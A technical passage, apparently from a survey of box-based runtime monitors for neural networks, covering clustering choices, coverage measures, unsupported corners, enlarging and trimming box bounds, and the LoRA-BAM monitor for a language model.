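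Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the effect of clustering on real images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied only the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters per class. The anomaly score was again the number of coordinates outside the best-fitting box.

With complete linkage, more clusters raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered it for near inputs on CIFAR-100. Single linkage gave almost the same result however many clusters there were. Average linkage usually came between complete and single linkage, and k-means did worse than complete linkage. The choice of algorithm mattered less for near inputs than for far ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the overall influence of these settings as minimal and did not tune them on validation data.

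They attribute the stable result of single linkage to its long, connected clusters, whose total volume hardly shrinks as *k* grows. In high dimensions, single linkage may also split off isolated vectors one at a time. In the extreme case, dividing 5,000 vectors into 70 clusters this way would leave 4,931 in one box, little different from the original box.

The decline on CIFAR-100 is consistent with its small classes. The square-root rule gives an average of 23 vectors per box on CIFAR-100 and 71 on CIFAR-10. At the rate of 2/(*n* + 1) per coordinate, a new normal input would fall outside its box in about 83 of every 1,000 coordinates on CIFAR-100 and about 28 on CIFAR-10. These are rough estimates because they ignore the choice of the best-fitting box and any difference between training images and new ones.

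The improvement on CIFAR-10 may occur because more clusters remove empty space between groups within a class, as Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest. But smaller boxes may also make the score more informative, even if a class has no separate groups. With a single box around 5,000 vectors, a new normal input falls outside the box in only about 0.4 of every 1,000 coordinates, so many normal and unusual inputs could have the same low count of coordinates outside the box. With smaller boxes, the counts are higher and can differ more.

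The advantage of complete linkage over k-means suggests that the composition of the clusters matters as well as their number. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this advantage to the weakness of distances to a mean in high dimensions. Differences in how the two algorithms treat outliers may also contribute. The experiment compared only clustering algorithms, but a comparison with random clusters of the same sizes would separate the effect of composition from that of number.

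Small clusters have other costs. Wu and colleagues warn that they increase the computing time and overfit the monitor to its training vectors.

### Clustering on one set of features and boxing on another

Clustering becomes harder as vectors gain coordinates, because the distances between them become more alike. Two *d*-dimensional vectors with independent normal coordinates are on average about √(2*d*) standard deviations apart, and this distance varies by only about 1. It is 8.9 ± 1 in 40 dimensions and 32 ± 1 in 512. A vector's nearest neighbour is then hardly closer than a random vector, so which vectors end up together depends on small random differences. Additional coordinates can still be useful for the boxes.

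This is why Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster the training inputs on a smaller set of features but compute each cluster's box from the full vectors. Only the box computation uses the clusters. At runtime, the monitor checks the full vector against the boxes without first assigning the input to a cluster.

For fully connected ReLU networks, the clustering feature is the activation pattern, which records a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The distance between two patterns is the Hamming distance, the number of neurons in which they differ. For example, 1101 and 1001 have a distance of 1.

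This choice follows from how ReLU networks compute. For all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes a single affine function (weighted sums of the inputs plus constants). Yahiaoui and colleagues prove that switching one neuron on or off changes this function's weight matrix by a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have. Inputs with similar patterns therefore go through similar calculations.

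Grouping by pattern also limits how many patterns a box can span. If a box built from values before ReLU includes both negative and positive values in *b* coordinates, it can cover up to 2ᵇ patterns, or 1,024 for ten such coordinates. In a cluster of similar patterns, most neurons are either active for all inputs or inactive for all, so *b* stays small.

But a pattern records only whether a neuron is active, not how strongly. Values of 0.1 and 50 both count as 1, so two inputs with identical patterns can be far apart in the coordinates of the box. Complete linkage also no longer limits the lengths of the box's sides, because its limit applies only to the features used for clustering.

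For convolutional networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues cluster on the fraction of each channel that is active and compare these fractions by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. They build the boxes from the full set of channel summaries and the penultimate layer. The table shows the AUROC in per cent for four choices of clustering features, with the box features held fixed.

| Clustering features | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
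|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel minimums | 94.3 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 78.2 |
| Channel maximums | 94.3 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 77.9 |
| Penultimate layer | 94.1 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 78.8 |
| Fractions active | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice changes results by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, the fractions do best for far inputs and worst for near ones, while the penultimate layer does the opposite. Both gaps are 1.4 points. For far inputs, that is close to the 1.2-point variation reported for the penultimate layer, but for near inputs the variation is only 0.5 points. Yahiaoui and colleagues use the fractions by default, but someone concerned mainly with near inputs would have reason to cluster on the penultimate layer.

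The same features can sometimes be used for both clustering and building the boxes. For two transformers, Yahiaoui and colleagues used the output of the last encoder block for both.

### Why cluster size hardly mattered in BAM

*BAM* also tests cluster size, using an object detector and k-means. For each class, Wu and colleagues collect the 1,024-coordinate activation vectors of the regions that the detector assigns to that class in its training images, leaving out low-confidence predictions. They compute a tight box for each cluster, then enlarge these until the boxes accept 95% of normal objects.

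They varied ρ from 100 to 300 and found that FPR95 hardly moved. They conclude that performance is "not sensitive" to the density.

The enlargement may explain this. In 1,024 dimensions, tight boxes around so few vectors would reject most normal objects. If the coordinates were independent and only the upper bounds mattered, a box around 300 vectors would accept about 3% of new normal inputs, and a box around 100 would accept about 0.004%. Correlation raises these rates, but the boxes probably still have to be enlarged considerably to reach 95%. Smaller boxes then need more enlargement, which could cancel the original difference in size.

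One kind of enlargement completely cancels the initial difference between boxes around small and large clusters. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the bounds are at their expected positions, and the builder moves every bound outward by the same distance. The bounds start 2.5 standard deviations from the mean for a box around 100 vectors and 2.9 for a box around 300. To accept 95% of normal inputs, both boxes need bounds at about 4.1 standard deviations. The final boxes are identical, so they also accept the same unusual inputs.

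But other ways of adjusting the monitor preserve part of the difference. Suppose the monitor adds up how far a vector lies outside the box in each coordinate, and accepts the vector if the sum is below a threshold. For unusual inputs whose coordinates all vary 10% more than normal, FPR95 is roughly 20% with 100 vectors and 40% with 300, under the same assumptions. Values slightly outside the smaller box can lie inside the larger one, where they add nothing to the sum. *BAM* falls between these two cases, because it uses the summed distance to decide which outlying vectors to include next, but then enlarges the boxes to contain them.

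The CIFAR results are also evidence against a complete cancellation. AUROC too removes the simple effect of a stricter monitor, but it still changed with the number of clusters under complete linkage. The comparison is imperfect because the network, clustering algorithm and score all differed.

The narrow range of ρ may be enough to explain the stable result in *BAM*. When a cluster grows from 100 to 300 vectors, the side of its box grows by only 15% if the coordinates are normally distributed. Even at the highest density, the monitor would have more than 2,300 boxes for a class with 700,000 vectors, probably enough to separate any large groups. A wider sweep would start with one box per class and record how many normal objects the boxes accept before enlargement. This would test whether the enlargement hides the effect of cluster size.

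## Measuring the empty space in the boxes

To measure how much empty space clustering has removed, a builder can compare the cluster boxes with the single box around all the vectors. Program analysts compare their abstractions by volume, as *Quantifying the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* does for intervals and more complicated shapes. Volume is less useful for cluster boxes, which often have a side of length zero and therefore no volume. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2021 work on resolution boxes by counting cells.

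### Clustering coverage

Wu and colleagues call the box around all *m* vectors the global box and divide each of its sides into *m* equal parts. With *d* coordinates, this produces *mᵈ* cells. The clustering coverage is the share of these cells that at least one cluster box touches. A box with a side of length zero still touches at least one cell, so it counts too.

They illustrate the count with the same five two-dimensional vectors as before. The global box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], and dividing each side into five parts gives 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The box around the three vectors on the left is [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0]. It stays within the first column, which ends at 0.28. Its lower edge is in the second row, which runs from 0.36 to 0.52, so it touches four cells, in rows two to five. The box around the other two vectors, [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], touches three cells,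 in columns three to five of the first row. The coverage is (4 + 3)/25 = 0.28.

In general, if a cluster box runs from *a′* to *b′* in a coordinate where the global box runs from *a* to *b*, it touches

⌈*m*(*b′* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)⌉ − ⌊*m*(*a′* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)⌋

parts of that side, or one part if *a′* = *b′*. Multiplying these numbers over all coordinates gives the number of cells. The formula printed in the paper has its two terms in the wrong order and gives −2 for the four rows in the example. Swapping them is not quite enough, because the printed formula rounds both terms up. It would then count one part too many wherever a cluster box starts at the global box's lower bound, and the example would come out at 14/25.

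The true volume ratio in the example is 0.09/0.72, or 0.125. The coverage is more than twice as high because a cell counts in full even if a box only reaches into its edge. More vectors make the cells finer, so the difference usually shrinks. If 5,000 vectors have 40 coordinates and a cluster box is half as long as the global box in each, rounding raises the coverage by only about 1.6%. But the excess multiplies across coordinates. With 500 vectors and 512 coordinates, such a box would have a coverage almost eight times its share of the volume.

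Low coverage is not a goal in itself. In the example, one box per vector would give the lowest coverage, 5/25, but would be useless.

### Overlapping boxes

There are too many cells to check one by one, about 6 × 10³⁷ for 6,000 vectors of one MNIST digit at the ten-neuron output layer. Wu and colleagues instead add up the coverages of the individual boxes, which gives an upper bound because it counts shared cells more than once. They then subtract the coverage of the intersection of every pair of boxes (2,415 pairs for 70 boxes) to get a lower bound. At the output layer on MNIST, the two bounds differed by less than 0.1%.

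The lower bound is not always valid, because two boxes can share a cell without intersecting. Suppose a global side runs from 0 to 1 in five equal parts, and two cluster boxes cover [0, 0.45] and [0.5, 1]. Each box touches three parts, including the middle one. The boxes don't intersect, so nothing is subtracted from the sum, and the lower bound is 6/5, although the true coverage is 1. This error is usually small when the cells are fine. The bound can also be far too low if many boxes overlap in the same place, and it is negative for four identical boxes.

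Random sampling can correct both errors. The builder picks a cluster box with probability proportional to its number of cells, picks one of its cells at random, and counts how many boxes touch that cell. The builder repeats this and estimates the true coverage by multiplying the upper bound by the average of 1/count.

### Making the numbers readable in high dimension

If every side of a cluster box is shorter than the matching side of the global box by the same factor, the cluster box's share of the global box's volume shrinks toward zero as coordinates are added. The table shows this share for one cluster box.

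| Side, relative to the global box | *d* = 10 | *d* = 40 | *d* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.015 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50% | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵ |

With 512 coordinates, a box that is only 1% shorter on every side appears to have removed more than 99% of the space.

Sampling random points from the global box to estimate the share that the cluster boxes fill does not help here. *A Note on Monte Carlo Integration in High Dimensions* (2022) shows that such an estimate can have a small absolute error and still be useless in relative terms. By its formula, 10,000 points determine the share to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, in any dimension. But if none of the points falls in a cluster box, the builder cannot tell a share of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹².

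Very small and very large products also cause numerical problems. In *Box Embeddings*, Chheda, Goyal and colleagues (2021) describe a software library that represents words and other items as boxes. They warn that above five dimensions, the product of the side lengths often falls outside the computer's number range, so the library calculates the logarithm of the volume by default. Cell counts grow even faster, and for 6,000 vectors the total no longer fits in a double-precision number once there are 82 coordinates.

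Logarithms also make the result easier to read. The builder divides each cluster side by the corresponding global side, averages the logarithms of these ratios over the coordinates, and reverses the logarithm to get a typical side ratio that does not shrink merely because *d* is large. *Discussions on non-probabilistic convex modelling for uncertain problems* (2018) defines a "standard volume ratio" for a similar purpose, removing the influence of dimension when comparing a shape with the box around it. For flat sides, whose logarithm is undefined, the builder can use the width of one cell.

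The next table applies this to the earlier examples of 1,000 vectors with 40 normally distributed coordinates, split into two boxes of 500.

| Data | Total volume ratio | Typical side | Shortest side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.08 | 92% | 50% |
| Two groups, 10 apart in 4 coordinates | 0.004 | 86% | 38% |
| Two groups, 10 apart in all 40 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 38% | 38% |

A separation in a few coordinates may barely show in the average, so it helps to list the individual ratios too. In the middle row, four sides shrink to 38% and the other 36 to 94%. A box around a random half of a single group would also have sides of about 94%, so those 36 coordinates show no sign of separate groups.

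### Searching for the useful range of τ

Wu and colleagues use coverage to narrow down the choice of the threshold τ, the smallest relative drop in inertia for which k-means adds another cluster. At τ = 1 there is one cluster, and the coverage is 1. At τ = 0 the splitting continues until practically every vector has its own cluster. In their experiments, coverage changed mostly at intermediate values of τ and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

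A binary search finds the upper end of this middle range:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and compute the coverage at its midpoint, using the average of the two bounds.
2. If the coverage is lower than at τ = 1 by more than a chosen tolerance, continue with the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, continue with the lower half.
3. Stop when the interval is short enough.

If the coverage starts to drop at τ = 0.3, the search tests 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, getting closer to 0.3. Seven tests locate the value to within 0.01. A second search finds the lower end by comparing the coverage with that at τ = 0. The builder then tries only values between the two. Storing the number of clusters found for each τ saves time. A smaller τ never needs fewer clusters, so the search for *k* can resume from the stored number.

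The method assumes that coverage never rises as τ falls. This is likely, but it isn't certain because k-means does not build *k* + 1 clusters by splitting one of the previous *k*.

High dimension is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example of one group with 40 independent coordinates, the first split lowers the coverage from 1 to about 0.08. If the coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, the first split lowers it to roughly 0.0001. All later changes in coverage are then smaller than an ordinary tolerance. The search therefore suits narrow layers, such as an output layer with ten neurons. For wider layers, it would be better to search on the typical side ratio.

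### Boxes around the network's mistakes

Coverage describes the boxes but not whether the space they contain is dangerous. Wu and colleagues add a second gauge that uses the network's own errors. For each class, they build one set of boxes around the vectors of correctly classified inputs and another around the vectors of inputs that the network wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

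- It accepts a vector that lies only in a box for correct predictions.
- It returns "uncertain" if the vector lies in both kinds of box.
- It rejects every other vector.

The second set of boxes never causes an additional rejection. It only turns some acceptances into uncertain verdicts.

The paper's toy network shows how this depends on clustering. The network correctly assigns four training inputs to class 1, with middle-layer vectors (0.08, 0.06), (0.18, 0.16), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7). It also wrongly assigns two class 2 inputs to class 1, with vectors (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38). A single box around the four correct vectors contains the whole box around the two mistakes. Splitting the correct vectors into two clusters gives the boxes [0.08, 0.18] × [0.06, 0.16] and [0.7, 0.8] × [0.6, 0.7], neither of which overlaps the box around the mistakes. The table shows the verdicts for three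 new inputs, all of which the network assigns to class 1.

| Input | Activation vector | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.1) | (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.35, 0.3) | (0.34, 0.33) | uncertain | reject |
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.58, 0.56) | accept | reject |

Many uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse, as here, or that the network puts correctly and incorrectly classified inputs in the same region. To distinguish the two, the builder lowers τ and checks whether the overlap disappears. But the overlap also disappears if the clusters become small enough, because boxes around single vectors overlap only if the vectors are identical. Wu and colleagues warn that the number of uncertain verdicts may fall to zero for this reason alone, which would make the boxes pointless.

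The boxes around mistakes can also be too small to be informative. The MNIST network classifies 99.76% of its training images correctly, which leaves 144 mistakes, or about 14 per class. If the ten output values were independent, a box around 14 vectors would contain only about 24% of new mistakes of the same kind. A low number of uncertain verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the network separates its classes well.

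### Results from 480 monitors

Wu and colleagues tested both gauges on MNIST with the 480 monitors they also used to compare layers, trying values of τ between 1 and 0.01. The normal inputs were the 10,000 MNIST test images, and the unusual ones were 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

At the output layer, the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures. Lowering τ could greatly reduce the misses, and the monitors accepted fewer normal images only when τ was very small, in most cases below 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that the boxes are too coarse at most settings. This agrees with their coverage measurements, in which changing τ made little difference to the boxes over much of its range.

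The effect of τ varied by class, and for classes 3, 5, 6 and 9 performance did not depend on it. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing τ separately for each class and layer. They report that this always achieved a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than using one common value. However, using the same τ for every class is one of the possible combinations, so the best combination can never score lower on the data used to select it. Measuring how much of the advantage remains requires new data.

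They suggest tuning τ by lowering it while watching the coverage and the number of uncertain verdicts. Once no uncertain verdicts remain, the builder watches the other verdicts. If lowering τ further catches more unusual inputs only by rejecting more normal ones, boxes may be the wrong shape for these vectors, or the network may not separate the two kinds of input. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, coarse clusters also produced many uncertain verdicts, which smaller values of τ removed.

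The experiment is good evidence that smaller clusters can reduce misses, but the exact numbers depend on the test data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan cite their own use of this pair of datasets as an example of unprincipled data collection. Clothing differs from digits in many ways, so a value of τ that works for clothing may fail for letters.

The equal numbers of normal and unusual images also raise the measured precision. Suppose a monitor rejects 80% of unusual inputs and 1% of normal ones. With equal numbers, 99% of the inputs it rejects are unusual. If only one input in 100 is unusual, that falls to 45%.

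### Searching for corners far from the training data

Coverage does not show where in a box the empty space lies or what the network does there. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) look for specific empty regions that a builder can test. They mark a narrow margin at both ends of each side of a box. A corner is a region where every coordinate lies in its lower or upper margin, so a monitor with *k* boxes in *d* dimensions has *k* · 2ᵈ corners. A corner is unsupported if it contains no training vector.

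A box with 40 coordinates has about 1.1 trillion corners, and one with 84 has about 2 × 10²⁵. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can support at most 60,000 of them, so an unsupported corner does not show that a box fits badly. If vectors filled a 40-dimensional box evenly and each margin took up 5% of a side, the chance of a given vector landing in any of the corners would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

To handle so many corners, Cheng, Wu and colleagues turn every activation vector into a string of bits. With three bits per neuron, 000 stands for the lower margin and 111 for the upper one. The space between them has two equal parts, 001 and 011. Moving from one part to the next changes exactly one bit, so the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of steps between the vectors, summed over all coordinates.

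In the two-dimensional example, the four corners are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Training vectors support 000000 and 111111. A search for corners far from the training strings discards 111000, because a training vector with the string 011000 is only one step away. The search keeps 000111, because the nearest training string is two steps away.

A binary decision diagram stores the strings as a network of yes-or-no questions about individual bits, in which strings with identical continuations share the same part of the diagram. The set of all corners is regular because each neuron's bits must be all 0 or all 1. With three bits per neuron, five questions per neuron are enough, so 200 questions describe all 1.1 trillion corners of a 40-dimensional box. The training strings are less regular, and their diagram can be much larger. Its size also depends on the order of the bits, and Cheng,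 Luttenberger and Yan note that finding the best order is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in all cases.

The search works on whole sets of strings. It subtracts the training strings from the set of all corners, which leaves the unsupported corners. It then expands the training set by letting one bit at a time take either value, which adds all strings at a distance of 1. It repeats this step up to a chosen distance, then subtracts the expanded set to leave only the corners beyond that distance. If the monitor has several boxes, the search also discards any corner that lies well inside another box.

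In their experiments, Cheng, Wu and colleagues examined corners more than three steps from all training data. This filter removes very few corners. With 40 neurons, at most 80 corners lie within three steps of any one training vector, so 60,000 vectors rule out fewer than one corner in 200,000. A useful ranking would need a much larger distance or a different criterion. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest estimating how probable each corner is.

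### Overconfidence in the corners and retraining

Cheng, Wu and colleagues applied the search to the layer before the output in two networks. This layer had 40 neurons in the MNIST network and 84 in the traffic-sign network. They took 1,000 unsupported corners from each monitor and ten random points from each corner. They then fed these points directly into the layers after the monitored one to see how the network would classify them. On MNIST, many points received a high softmax probability for some class, so a vector at one of these points would pass the monitor and also produce a confident prediction.

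They then retrained the network to give low-confidence outputs in these places. The retraining data consisted of the original training vectors, with their usual labels, and the corner points, with a target probability of 1/10 for every digit. Only the layers after the monitored one changed, so the activation vectors stayed the same and the boxes remained valid.

After retraining, the corner points received probabilities of about 1/10. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and rose from 98.8% to 98.84% on the test images. The monitor still accepts vectors in the corners, so the system also has to treat a low softmax probability as a warning. The reported improvement covers only the corners used for retraining, about one in a billion of those in the box, so the network may still be confident in the others.

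### Whether an input can reach a corner

A corner matters for safety only if some input produces a vector there. Yahiaoui and colleagues could inspect this directly in a small network with two inputs. They built 30 boxes covering all its hidden neurons and drew the part of the input plane that each box accepts. Such a network's vectors form at most a two-dimensional surface, so almost all of the volume of a box with more than two dimensions is unreachable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, far more than the 40 monitored neurons, so the number of inputs alone does not rule out any corner.

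Cheng, Wu and colleagues tried to create images for particular corners of a box. They first looked for the part of an image responsible for each neuron's highest and lowest values, hoping to combine these parts into a new image. This failed because the parts overlapped. For a 20 km/h sign, largely the same area was responsible for both extremes.

Their other method starts from a training image and changes its pixels step by step to minimise

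‖*v* − *p*‖ − λ · (classification error),

where *v* is the image's activation vector, *p* is a point in the corner and λ sets the weight of the error. The method thus looks for an image that is close to the corner and that the network misclassifies. It found some. In one case, the altered image of a 1 produced a vector in the chosen corner, and the network classified it as a 4. With narrow margins, the search often had difficulty reaching the corner. That does not prove that no such image exists, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues point out that only formal verification can settle the question.

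## Enlarging, trimming and scoring

A tight box rejects some new normal inputs, and a single outlier can set its bounds, so builders often move the bounds after computing the boxes. Moving them outward reduces false alarms but increases misses, and moving them inward does the opposite. Builders can also replace the yes-or-no answer with a score and choose the threshold later.

### Enlarging every side

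The simplest rule enlarges every side by the same percentage. Henzinger and colleagues replace an interval with midpoint *m* and half-length *r* by

[*m* − (1 + γ)*r*, *m* + (1 + γ)*r*].

On MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, γ = 0.09 was the smallest enlargement that removed all false alarms. This value was chosen from results on the test images, so new images may still cause some. Enlarging a box by 9% in each of 40 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 31.

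The builder finds the smallest γ that would admit a rejected vector by dividing the vector's distance from the midpoint by the box's half-length in each coordinate, taking the largest ratio and subtracting 1. In the worked example with two classes, the box for class A has its midpoint at (0.41, 0.48) and half-lengths of 0.11 and 0.03. The rejected vector (0.20, 0.24) has ratios of 1.9 and 8, so γ would have to be 7. The second ratio is much larger because the box is narrower in that coordinate, although the vector is about equally far from the midpoint in both.

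Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, use the standard deviation instead of the side length. If *s* is the standard deviation of a coordinate within the cluster, the interval [*a*, *b*] becomes

[*a* − Δ*s*, *b* + Δ*s*].

A single extreme vector has less influence on *s* than on the side length, so it adds less to the enlargement, but it still sets the bound from which the enlargement starts.

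Neither rule changes a side of length zero, because *r* and *s* are both zero there. A neuron with the interval [0, 0] therefore still causes a rejection whenever it is active, however large γ or Δ is. Adding a fixed amount to every side solves this, but the same amount may be large for one neuron and negligible for another.

### Enlarging until 95% are accepted

Builders often fix the share of normal inputs to accept and let the data determine the enlargement. In *BAM*, Wu and colleagues do this in three steps:

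1. For each normal vector outside the boxes, add up how far it lies outside a box in each coordinate, and keep the smallest sum over all boxes of the class.
2. Sort the vectors by this distance.
3. Enlarge the boxes to include the nearest vector, then the next, until they accept 95% of the normal vectors.

Per-coordinate enlargement widens a box only in the coordinates where normal vectors fell outside it. *BAM* describes using one buffer per coordinate, applied at both ends. If a box is [0, 1] × [0, 1] and the nearest outside vector is (1.1, 0.5), the buffer is 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so the new box is [−0.1, 1.1] × [0, 1]. The lower bound of the first coordinate moves too, although no vector fell below it.

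The 95% figure applies to the vectors that guided the enlargement. A smaller share of new normal inputs may fall inside the box, as with a tight box, because the admitted vectors can set many separate bounds across the 1,024 dimensions.

A rule with a single adjustable number avoids this problem. Suppose the builder sets aside 999 normal vectors, uses them for neither the network nor the boxes, and calculates the smallest γ at which each would be accepted. If γ is set to the 950th smallest of these values, a new normal input is accepted with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the new vector and the 999 others are exchangeable, so its required γ is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. The guarantee holds in any dimension and for boxes of any quality, and the same method works for Δ. The guarantee does not limit misses. If more than 5% of the normal vectors are nonzero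 at a neuron whose interval is [0, 0], no finite γ is large enough.

### Cutting off the extreme values

*RangeAD* moves the bounds inward. Hinkamp and colleagues use the interval

[Q(*q*), Q(1 − *q*)]

for each neuron, where Q(*q*) is the value below which a share *q* of the recorded activations lies. With *q* = 0, this is the ordinary tight interval. With *q* = 1% and 1,000 vectors, it leaves out about ten values at each end, so one corrupted image no longer sets a bound.

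Trimming removes three properties of a tight box. Vectors used to build the box may fall outside it. A neuron's interval can shrink as vectors are added, for example when an early sample happened to contain too many large values. Building the box one vector at a time also requires storing more than two numbers per neuron. For the 100,000 images that Hinkamp and colleagues used with their vision network, exact 1% quantiles require storing the 1,000 smallest and 1,000 largest values of each neuron.

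A trimmed box would also reject most normal inputs if a single violation were enough to reject an input. With *q* = 1%, an average normal input violates 2% of the intervals, or about 350 of the 17,664 neurons in the larger vision experiment. *RangeAD* therefore uses the number of violations as an anomaly score.

Hinkamp and colleagues tested the method mainly on 12 tabular datasets on subjects such as housing, weather and criminal sentencing. They chose datasets with at least 30 features and several normal classes, on which their classifier reached at least 70% accuracy. The classifiers were small networks with hidden layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons, and the monitor read the first two hidden layers before ReLU. The monitor's average AUROC was at least 79% at all three sizes, compared with 76% for the best of 18 other detectors, an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct normal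 data and reconstructs unusual data badly). Scoring took about 2 milliseconds, not counting the classifier's computation, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for the fastest competitor.

They also compared three ways of setting the bounds. Widening the range between the minimum and maximum gave the fewest false alarms, but its AUROC never exceeded 76%. Trimmed intervals and intervals extended outward from the quartiles both reached nearly 80%, but the quartile-based ones caused many more false alarms when the monitor rejected inputs with violations in at least 10% of the neurons. Wide intervals probably do worse because they leave most violation counts near zero, as large clusters do on CIFAR-10.

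The best *q* depends on the data. In a network for city sounds, where gunshots were the unusual class, reducing *q* from 1% to 0.1% raised AUROC from 88.0% to 91.4%. For astronomy pictures in the vision network, the same change lowered AUROC from 96.3% to 95.9%.

More surprisingly, the method already beat almost all its competitors on the tabular data before the classifier was trained. An untrained neuron computes a random weighted sum of the features, so its range can reveal inputs for which that sum is extreme. Part of the method's success on these datasets therefore has little to do with what the network learned, although training improved the results further.

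### Intervals from the mean and standard deviation

A builder can also set each neuron's interval from its mean and standard deviation instead of its extremes. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes an interval that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean, which contains about 99.7% of a normal distribution. But a box of such intervals accepts only 90% of normal inputs with 40 independent coordinates, and 25% with 512. Unlike a tight box, this box does not accept more inputs as the builder adds vectors, because the standard deviation settles at a fixed value.

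Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combine these intervals with clustering. They split each class into clusters with k-means. For each cluster, they give every neuron an interval that should contain 95% of its values, about two standard deviations on either side of the mean. For a new input, the monitor checks whether each neuron's value is inside its interval in the nearest clusters, and raises an alarm if too few are. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 90% of correctly classified normal images it has not seen before.

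They aimed to catch wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs as such, so they counted misclassified normal images among the targets and left out unusual images that the network classified correctly. The table shows the share of wrong predictions that triggered an alarm in a CIFAR-10 network, with the monitor reading the last hidden layer before ReLU.

| Images behind the wrong predictions | One cluster per class | Three clusters per class |
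|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 5% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3% | 20% |
| Traffic signs | 19% | 39% |
| Textures | 4% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise | 3% | 19% |

Clustering helped in every case, and also in a traffic-sign network, where alarms on misclassified signs rose from 22% to 50%. This is unusually direct evidence that clusters help by separating different kinds of vectors. The improvement cannot come from smaller samples, because an interval of two standard deviations does not become systematically shorter when it is computed from fewer vectors. It cannot come from a stricter monitor either, because both monitors have the same target for false alarms.

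The monitor is still weak on CIFAR-10. With three clusters, it misses about 80% of the wrong predictions on CIFAR-100 images while rejecting around 10% of correctly classified normal images. With one cluster, it mostly raises fewer alarms on wrong predictions than it is meant to raise on correct ones. Many of the vectors behind these errors apparently lie near the middle of the class's range, where a single interval per neuron cannot exclude them.

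Clustering had the opposite effect on a monitor that also records correlations between neurons. Its alarm rate on misclassified CIFAR-10 images fell from 24% with one cluster to 16% with three. This may be because the correlations already capture much of what clustering adds and are harder to estimate from smaller clusters.

### How the rules depend on cluster size

The next table compares the rules for independent, normally distributed coordinates. The first three numeric columns give the expected length of one side in standard deviations. The last two give the error rates of a 40-coordinate box built from 1,000 vectors. The box rejects any vector with at least one violation. The unusual inputs are the same invented ones as before, whose coordinates all vary 1.5 times as much as normal.

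| Rule | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight box | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 8% | 29% |
| γ = 0.09 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 3% | 47% |
| Δ = 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 1% | 60% |
| 1% cut off at each end | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 55–60% | below 1% |
| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 84% | below 0.1% |

A fixed γ adds more length to the boxes of large clusters than to those of small ones, although the large clusters need it least. A fixed Δ adds the same length to every box, so the original difference between large and small clusters remains. The last two rules largely remove the effect of *n*, and a box's remaining looseness comes from the mix of vectors in its cluster.

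Trimming and using the standard deviation also limit the effect of outliers. In the earlier example of a corrupted image among 1,000 vectors, enlarging the tight box with γ = 0.09 would lengthen its side from 23 to 25. The corrupted image leaves the trimmed side at about 4.6 and lengthens the side based on the standard deviation only from 4.0 to 4.7.

The high false-alarm rates in the last two rows disappear if the monitor allows a few violations. With intervals of two standard deviations, a normal input violates 1.8 of the 40 intervals on average, and an invented unusual input violates 7.3. A monitor that allows up to four violations has a false-alarm rate of 4% and misses 12% of the unusual inputs. The box with γ = 0.09 has almost the same false-alarm rate but misses 47%.

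But tolerating violations makes the monitor worse at catching a large deviation in a single neuron. An input that is normal except for one coordinate, which is 8 standard deviations too high, uses only one of the four permitted violations. The tolerant monitor accepts about 90% of such inputs, while the enlarged box rejects practically all of them. Which rule is better therefore depends on whether unusual inputs deviate slightly in many neurons or strongly in a few.

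### LoRA-BAM: boxes in a language model

*LoRA-BAM* applies the Δ rule to a language model adapted to a narrow subject. Such a model may confidently answer questions outside its subject, and the monitor is meant to filter out such questions.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapts a large model with little computation. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. For an incoming vector *v*, the layer computes *Wv* + *BAv*. In this experiment, *A* reduces *v* to 32 numbers, and *B* expands them again. The monitor uses *Av* because the adaptation to the new subject passes through these numbers. It clusters the vectors of the training questions with k-means and encloses each cluster in a box. There are no classes, so the monitor rejects a question only if its vector lies outside every box.

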